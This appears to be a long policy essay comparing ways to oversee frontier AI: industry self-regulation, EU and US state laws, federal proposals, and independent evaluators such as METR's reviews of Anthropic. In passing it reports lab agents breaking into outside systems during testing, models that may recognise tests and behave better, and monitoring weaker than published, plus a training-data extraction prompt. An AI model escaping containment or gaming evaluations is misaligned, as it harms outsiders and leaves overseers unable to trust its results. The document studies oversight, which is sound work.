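Newer models soon reach the maximum score on a benchmark, which then can't distinguish between them. Evaluators often report results without saying how uncertain they are. A certificate describes a model as it was when tested, but the developer may change the model the following week. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that the body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and state plainly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

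The secret tests and quarterly updates that Hassabis suggests are part of an answer. But a test that decides whether a company may sell its product needs to be more reliable than one that only informs the public. A company that failed on a provisional score would have good grounds to challenge the result. Hassabis writes that mandatory testing "could quickly follow" once the protocol works, which seems optimistic given the current state of the science.

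According to Nguyen and colleagues, AI evaluators might have to handle a finding that is itself a national security asset, such as the discovery that a model can break into widely used software, which FINRA's examiners have never had to do. The body would also be an obvious target for foreign spies because it would have early access to every frontier model. If it worked too closely with the intelligence agencies, it could turn into a branch of them without their legal protections, but if it kept too far away, dangerous capabilities could go unexamined until an adversary found them. Nguyen and colleagues propose a small group with security clearance that would pass on information about threats without writing the tests. The public would see general ratings, each company would get confidential findings about its own models, and the details of dangerous capabilities would be classified.

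Allied governments may not accept an American body, funded by American companies, as a legitimate judge of international standards. Americans may also distrust a body that tests for the dangers companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect funding for assessments of people's rights.

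Thomas, by contrast, limits his SRO to catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. This narrower job looks more manageable, because a body that also had to assess inequality would need different experts and face many more political fights. But an SRO with such a limited scope could not be the industry's only supervisor.

### Who would control it

A regulator may not be independent if the companies it oversees pay for it. Nguyen and colleagues compare such a regulator to credit rating agencies, which charged the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let the industry fund shared testing tools but require neutral funding for defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, a research institute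 with long experience of classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. This arrangement would be more independent of industry than FINRA is, but they do not identify who would provide the neutral funding.

Graham Steele is also cautious because of financial history. In *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he accepts that an SRO could be one part of AI regulation but argues that it must never replace public oversight. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

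FINRA's past gives some support to this worry. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 a scandal broke over dealers avoiding prices that ended in an odd eighth of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and their profits high. On 8 August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee Nasdaq adequately and that dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. Under the settlement, NASD had to accept 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in its governance (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026).

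The SEC had supervised NASD for decades by then. Federal supervision did not stop members from capturing NASD, but it did give the SEC the power to repair the damage.

FINRA now wants to undo part of that reform. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board, of 13 to 20 members, on which industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two. The industry could also hold majorities on several important committees, but not the audit committee. FINRA is separately asking to be released from the 1996 undertaking on its board's make-up. According to Bureaucracy Times, it argues that the old conflict largely disappeared when NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that its professional staff, independent adjudicators and the SEC would still protect its independence. The SEC was considering the proposal in late November.

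FINRA's point about Nasdaq is reasonable, but an AI body run by frontier developers would begin with the kind of conflict that FINRA says it has left behind, because its members would be writing the rules for their own products. The request also shows that a public majority can be temporary. This matters because Nguyen and colleagues had cited FINRA's public majority in July as its safeguard against conflicts of interest, though they also warned that even public members can acquire conflicts over time.

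Thomas replies that every form of regulation can be captured, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby in private. An SRO would at least move the argument into a formal process with public comment. It would have perhaps a dozen members, so each would have more influence but also be easier to watch. A frontier developer would find it harder to hide misconduct than Bernie Madoff did among thousands of brokerage firms. Thomas still wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. The Standards Authority, as reported, would have no such agency above it, so nobody could force it to reform as the SEC forced NASD to in 1996.

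Members might also write rules that keep out their rivals. Thomas thinks this danger is smaller in AI than among brokers, because compliance adds little to the billions of dollars a frontier model already costs. He may be right about cost, but a rule can exclude a competitor without being expensive. Suppose the body required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. Companies that keep their weights private could easily comply, but a developer that publishes its weights could not. Such a rule might have a good safety reason, and it would also remove some of the cheapest competition. Hassabis's seats for open-source representatives would help if there were enough of them to affect a vote.

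### Whether a private body may use public power

Giving the body more power creates a constitutional problem. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, published by the Cato Institute, explains that Congress generally cannot give coercive power to a private party and leave it unsupervised. Courts have let private bodies help run regulatory programmes when public officials kept the final authority. The more a private body can do to companies that never agreed to its rules, the more closely the government has to supervise it. But close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

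Frazier shows this happening in finance. A 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who became chairman of the SEC a few years later, said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door". After failures emerged, Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to review the private regulators' decisions and change their rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded, at a preliminary stage of the case, that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

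An AI body that could block a release would face the same objection, with billions of dollars at stake. Thomas would give the supervising agency the final say over rules and enforcement. That might well satisfy the courts, but it doesn't address Frazier's concern that such a body would gradually become a slower federal regulator under another name.

Frazier would split the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency with expertise in its subject. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models were covered and set minimum tests. The private bodies could update technical standards continuously and carry out routine audits. A federal agency would either make any decision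 to impose a penalty, compel disclosure or block a release, or promptly review it before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for those reviews and decide whether a model could remain in use during an appeal.

This would put the slow procedures where they are most needed. But a general-purpose model can raise cybersecurity and biological risks at the same time, so one release might need clearance from several bodies. Frazier acknowledges that companies might look for the most lenient body, so he wants a common federal minimum. His plan also relies on agencies having the expertise to supervise the private evaluators, though he describes existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks.

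The constitutional objection hardly applies to the Standards Authority as planned, because the government would not delegate any power to it. The objection would arise at the second stage of Hassabis's proposal, when a company would have to pass the body's tests to release a model in the United States, even if it had never agreed to them.

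## The case for government rules and enforcement

A private body can force its rules on unwilling companies only if Congress gives it the legal authority to do so. Supporters of government regulation would rather have public officials use that authority themselves. They can accept that developers know far more about AI than officials do, because their argument is mainly about who gets hurt when a developer takes a risk and who has the right to decide whether to take it.

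*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why policymakers should not rely on self-regulation. Developers' interests differ from the public's, so the market will probably push them to spend too little on safety. Their systems can harm people who neither make nor buy them. And democratic governments should have a say in a technology that could transform society.

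### Harm to outsiders and the right to decide

Economists call the harm a business does to people who have no part in its dealings a negative externality. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, is an example. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests and could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful supplier.

Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $50 million and reduce the chance of an accident costing outsiders $20 billion by half a percentage point. On average the testing would prevent $100 million of harm, so it is worth doing. But if the company can pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt, the testing would save it just $25 million in expected compensation. The company would be better off financially if it skipped the testing, even if the courts were sure to make it pay everything it could. Schuett and colleagues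 warn that some costs may exceed what developers can pay. A rule that applies before the accident can require testing that the threat of paying compensation would not prompt the company to do.

As Thomas argued, competition adds to the problem because the extra month would also give rivals a lead. By mid-July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for outside testing of frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. They may want protection from one another's haste, though critics suspect a worse motive.

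A law also binds companies that would not volunteer. Amazon and Microsoft have no obligations under the Joint Commitment because they did not sign it. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it is still bound by the AI Act, the law underlying the code. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that companies that have not signed the code can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

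The argument from democratic authority applies even to careful developers with excellent intentions, because they would still be deciding how much risk millions of other people should run. Schuett and colleagues think the argument would become stronger if a company built AI that matched or exceeded people across most kinds of mental work. Voters can at least replace a government. In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, partly because of worries about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk (2026) mentions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. But the argument gives more support to laws that a legislature has debated than to officials using their own discretion, and the United States has so far relied mostly on the latter.

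### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the companies that make AI and the organisations that use it. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The threshold for systemic risk depends mainly on the computing power used to train the model. A developer that expects a model still in training to cross this threshold must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

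A second set of duties covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets into a university. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it and stop it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must also report risks and incidents, and tell workers if it uses the system in their workplace. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives December 2027 as the earliest start date for the deployer's duties.

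*Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act requires a provider to specify measures for human oversight but does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category. An agent working on a car rental company's database, like the one at PocketOS, would probably fall outside it too, so these duties would not have helped even if PocketOS had been in Europe and the rules had already applied.

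National authorities enforce the EU AI Act for most AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on their own models. The Act gives citizens no right to sue, so enforcement depends almost entirely on these public bodies.

### From a request for documents to a recall

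The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three powers of increasing severity. The AI Office can first demand documents. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must provide access, including to source code. If the Office finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

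The Commission can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Christoph calculates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. A company under scrutiny can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The White House has not done this with the Joint Commitment.

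The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from companies that build on other developers' models. It already faced a more difficult case in the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thinks the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

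In October the Commission asked both companies for details. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would say only that it was still assessing the replies.

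The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but Stanciuc reports that legal experts question this reading. If the experts are right, the EU has much less power over experiments that harm strangers than over products that harm their buyers, which it can recall, even though the argument from externalities is strongest when strangers are harmed.

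The process is also slow. Christoph compares it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months after the law's main duties took effect in 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Do regulators know enough?

People who doubt that governments can supervise AI usually say that governments lack access and expertise. The EU can get access, since it can demand documents and source code that a company would never show a voluntary body, but it has more trouble finding people who can understand them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers were about to begin. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has about 30 people working almost entirely on the risks from agents, which are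 only part of what the EU unit must cover.

The EU's AI Office pays senior technical staff less than Britain's AI Security Institute and leading AI companies do. *Regulating AI Agents* puts the base salary for a senior technical post at the AI Office between $52,000 and $109,000. The British institute, also a public body, pays $126,000 to $175,000, and leading AI companies typically pay $241,000 to $422,000 in their European offices. The AI Office also lacks a clear source of computing power for its own tests, while the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

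Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators have limited expertise. They think regulators are better at judging whether a company's safety practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and so should start by making those judgments. This is easier for officials, but they would still need skilled testers to notice when someone else's test was too easy.

Without such people, an enforcement agency has to take companies at their word. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. Even the strongest public regime in force therefore relies partly on self-supervision. The signatories wrote that the EU should build the capacity to check developers' claims, for example about computing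 power and test results.

### Laws in California and New York

American states have chosen lighter rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

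New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These penalties are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that California's main duties cover, while EU fines can reach 3%. Neither state can block a release, and a break-in that injures nobody may not count as a critical incident. But California's law does apply to models before they go on sale. Large developers must regularly send summaries to the state of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. It is unclear whether the EU has authority at that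 stage.

Both states decide who must comply based mainly on the developer, whereas the EU decides based on the model or its intended use. The states' approach avoids many arguments over how to classify a system, but *Regulating AI Agents* points out that it may miss a very capable agent built by a small company.

### The US federal arrangement

The federal government has no comparable law. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

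The government nonetheless used much stronger powers that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios reports that fear of cyberattacks prompted both interventions, which it calls "improvised regulation". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's approach as licensing in practice, with much still unsettled.

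| Regime | Main duty | Who checks | Penalty or power to stop a model | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most powerful, test it, reduce risks and report incidents | AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Enforceable since August 2026; no recall so far |
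| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers design for oversight; deployers monitor and keep logs | Mostly national authorities | Fines, withdrawal or recall | Duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation; no power to block a release | In force since January 2026 |
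| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with faster reports | New state office; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no power to block a release | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal arrangement | None; companies may offer access before release | Federal testers | Export controls | In use since June 2026; details unpublished |

The Commerce Department took two models off the market while the EU, months after the break-ins, was still reading the companies' replies. Acting that quickly matters a great deal if a model really is dangerous.

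Government supervision can be arbitrary when its rules are secret. A company under investigation by the European Commission knows its legal duties, can argue its case, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review a fine. By contrast, the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell what standard a model must meet or whether officials treat competing companies alike. Voters cannot judge whether officials are using this power well, which weakens the government's claim to democratic authority. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would address most of these problems.

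### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals for such a statute that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. None is law, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

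Proposals for government rules differ in how early the government could step in. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could evaluate a model and block it, but without a standard to cite, it would probably have to show what was wrong with that particular model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. This offers outsiders more protection, but an understaffed regulator could hold up every release, including the safe ones. The EU has avoided that risk by not requiring official approval before a model goes on sale.

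The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators on site could also examine models that a company uses only internally. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

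Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something similar. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture". Axios had described in July how strict rules could favour the largest companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

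Sacks's concern about regulatory capture is reasonable for approval before release, because a company can't compete without it. The concern is less convincing against a duty to report incidents, which costs little and keeps nobody out of the market. Legislators can also exempt smaller developers, as California largely does, though they may then miss a dangerous model from a small firm. The present arrangement is also vulnerable to capture, since companies with good government contacts are best placed to negotiate under unpublished rules.

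### Developers in other countries

The EU's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Most large developers want European customers, so the Commission has real influence over American companies, despite opponents' argument that national rules will burden only domestic ones. It has much less influence over a developer that sells nothing in Europe, and a recall achieves little once people have downloaded a model's weights. The Commission also relies on national authorities for any physical coercion, and they cannot enter a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

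The United States has the same difficulty with Chinese developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies, according to Axios. Its members would use access to frontier models and markets to make others comply. That could work while other countries need American models, but the pressure would weaken as Chinese developers caught up.

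Otherwise, each government would have to supervise its own developers, and most are not ready to. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had reasonably good institutions on paper but were weaker at testing models, verifying companies' claims and holding companies accountable. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without these, a government may learn that a model has broken into somebody's systems only if the developer chooses to announce it.

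## The case for independent auditors, evaluators and insurers

A government that can't test AI models well could rely on private specialists who can. An independent evaluator can study a company's secrets under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its conclusions. Supporters see this as a middle way between trusting the companies and waiting for a large public regulator.

Some developers want outside checks too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the evidence, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can look at that evidence on the public's behalf. How useful this is depends on what the company shows them and whether they can criticise it without harming their own interests.

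### What outsiders can check

The simplest check is to give the model difficult tasks and measure how well it does. An evaluator needs little more than an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its own hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model METR had evaluated could complete. METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks weren't hard enough to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, so METR based that judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

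Some problems would remain even with harder tasks. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still have dangerous knowledge, so evaluators need a version without the usual safeguards to test for it. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. And no test of a model can show how well the company protects the weights or what its staff do with unreleased versions.

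An auditor examines the company, comparing what it does with a stated standard. This requires access to internal policies and incident records, and interviews with staff. Auditors should also choose which records to sample, since a company will offer the ones that make it look best. Even a thorough audit can miss a danger that the standard doesn't cover.

Auditors of frontier AI have hardly any standard to use. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because it learned in training to pass such tests. Cotra still thinks outside auditors could be valuable. But the auditors that the Joint Commitment's signatories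 must hire by 31 December will have to rely heavily on their own judgement.

Independent researchers can find flaws without special access. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began printing passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI and gave it 90 days before they published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. OpenAI's own testers could have tried the same prompt, but no team can think of every test.

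These researchers mostly need permission. Companies' terms of service often forbid the kind of probing that reveals flaws, so a researcher acting in good faith may lose an account or face a lawsuit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who follow agreed rules, and a way to pass reports on to other developers whose models may have the same flaw. These measures would be inexpensive and useful, but they wouldn't replace an audit, because volunteers choose what to examine and can't probe a model that the company uses only internally.

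An insurer checks a company to decide whether to cover it and what to charge. It needs the company's security records, incident history and some idea of what customers do with the product. It will tend to ignore harms for which nobody could claim money from the company, such as gradual damage to the news media. It may also misjudge the risk of accidents that have never happened.

### Who pays the auditor

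Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In September 2026 it chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, with staff working inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a harsh report could upset a company that is both its client and its supplier. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

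The best evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants that could pollute heavily needed an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

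About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Reports under the old system were largely unreliable. Auditors found that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest people.

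The plants then cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator. The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

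Frontier AI has the same conflict of interest but lacks most of the conditions that made the solution work.

| Gujarat | Frontier AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of plants and many auditors, so random assignment was easy | Six companies under the Joint Commitment, and few qualified evaluators |
| A central fund paid the auditors | The company pays, or the evaluator raises its own money |
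| Another team could repeat a measurement with the same instruments | Outsiders can repeat some model tests, but not a judgement about confidential evidence |
| The law set a limit for each pollutant | Companies mostly set their own limits |
| The regulator could close a plant | The Joint Commitment has no announced penalty; the EU can order a recall |

Central payment would be the easiest of these to copy, because the six signatories could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the auditors without waiting for Congress. Repeat checks would also help wherever a test gives a clear result. But honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because they went to a regulator with the power to punish, and an honest report about an AI company might change much less without such a regulator.

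### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic more closely than outsiders have examined almost any other AI company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses the danger that its models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes situations. It argues that the models are probably not very capable of doing harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent less extreme misalignment from causing a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

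In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

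Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less faith in the alignment training and the safeguards, and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capabilities are only temporarily reassuring, because Anthropic's main effort goes into making its models more capable.

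METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true.

On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for future work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

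Redactions mattered a great deal in METR's next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, although a rate of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

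Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since faster competitors could make everyone less safe, but it also suits Anthropic commercially.

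The August report shows why differences between private and public versions matter. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its work by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure than two was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

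METR's critics doubt that it can restrain Anthropic at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify METR's staff from this work.

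METR's record weakens the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research as very low, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. An evaluator afraid of upsetting Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since Anthropic can carry on even if METR announces that a risk is too high.

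### Regulatory markets

An outside checker would have much more influence if companies needed its approval. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed a system of this kind. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield studies law and economics. Their example is commercial drones, which an attacker could confuse by feeding altered images to the AI model on board. A regulatory market for drones would work roughly as follows:

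1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents from these attacks.
2. Private organisations apply for licences to regulate drone companies, and must show that their methods can achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires every drone company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets the company choose which one.
4. The private regulator sets detailed technical requirements for its clients and checks that they comply.
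5. The government monitors the results, and suspends or removes the licence of a regulator that fails to achieve the outcome.

The public still decides how much safety it wants, which is the main difference from self-regulation. Private regulators compete to provide that safety at a lower cost, so they have a reason to invent better tests and hire good engineers. Officials don't have to write technical rules that will be out of date within months. A private regulator could also work in several countries if their governments all recognised its licence.

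However, the private regulators might compete to be lenient. A company choosing between two licensed regulators will be tempted to pick the less demanding one, and the stricter one will lose business. Clark and Hadfield take this danger seriously, and discuss the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed after the US aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Clark and Hadfield find more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices and in British legal services, where a public board oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers.

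The main protection against lenient private regulators is the government's power to remove their licences. This should work for drones, because drones would crash often enough for the government to see which regulators were bad at their job. It would work much less well for catastrophes. A lenient regulator whose methods left a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The government would therefore have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results, which would take much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. Reports of near misses would help, but most countries don't have a stable system for collecting them.

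A private regulator of frontier AI would also have very few customers. If it had three, all of them would know that losing one would cost it perhaps a third of its income.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Later proposals would reward companies for taking part instead of forcing them to. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball suggested that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer. Certification would protect these developers from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

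California's SB 813, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, had a similar design. The state attorney general would have chosen private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify developers. Under an early version of the bill, a developer could have used its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by a certified model. The attorney general could have dropped a certifier that lost its independence or whose certified model did significant harm. The bill did not pass that year.

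Legal protection is an attractive reward for certification because it is worth the most to companies that fear large claims. But it could give certifiers more reason to compete by being lenient. Under Clark and Hadfield's plan, a company that picks a lenient regulator saves some money and effort. Under these proposals, it would also gain legal protection, making a lenient certifier more attractive. If the certifier made a mistake, people injured as a result might go uncompensated. A legislature could reduce these problems by limiting the protection to certain claims or by withdrawing it from developers that mislead their certifiers.

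### When insurance makes companies safer

An insurer has a more direct reason to be strict than a certifier, because it pays when something goes wrong. But insurance can make a company careless, since the company no longer bears the full cost of an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the benefit outweighs this moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but it did not fund the research.

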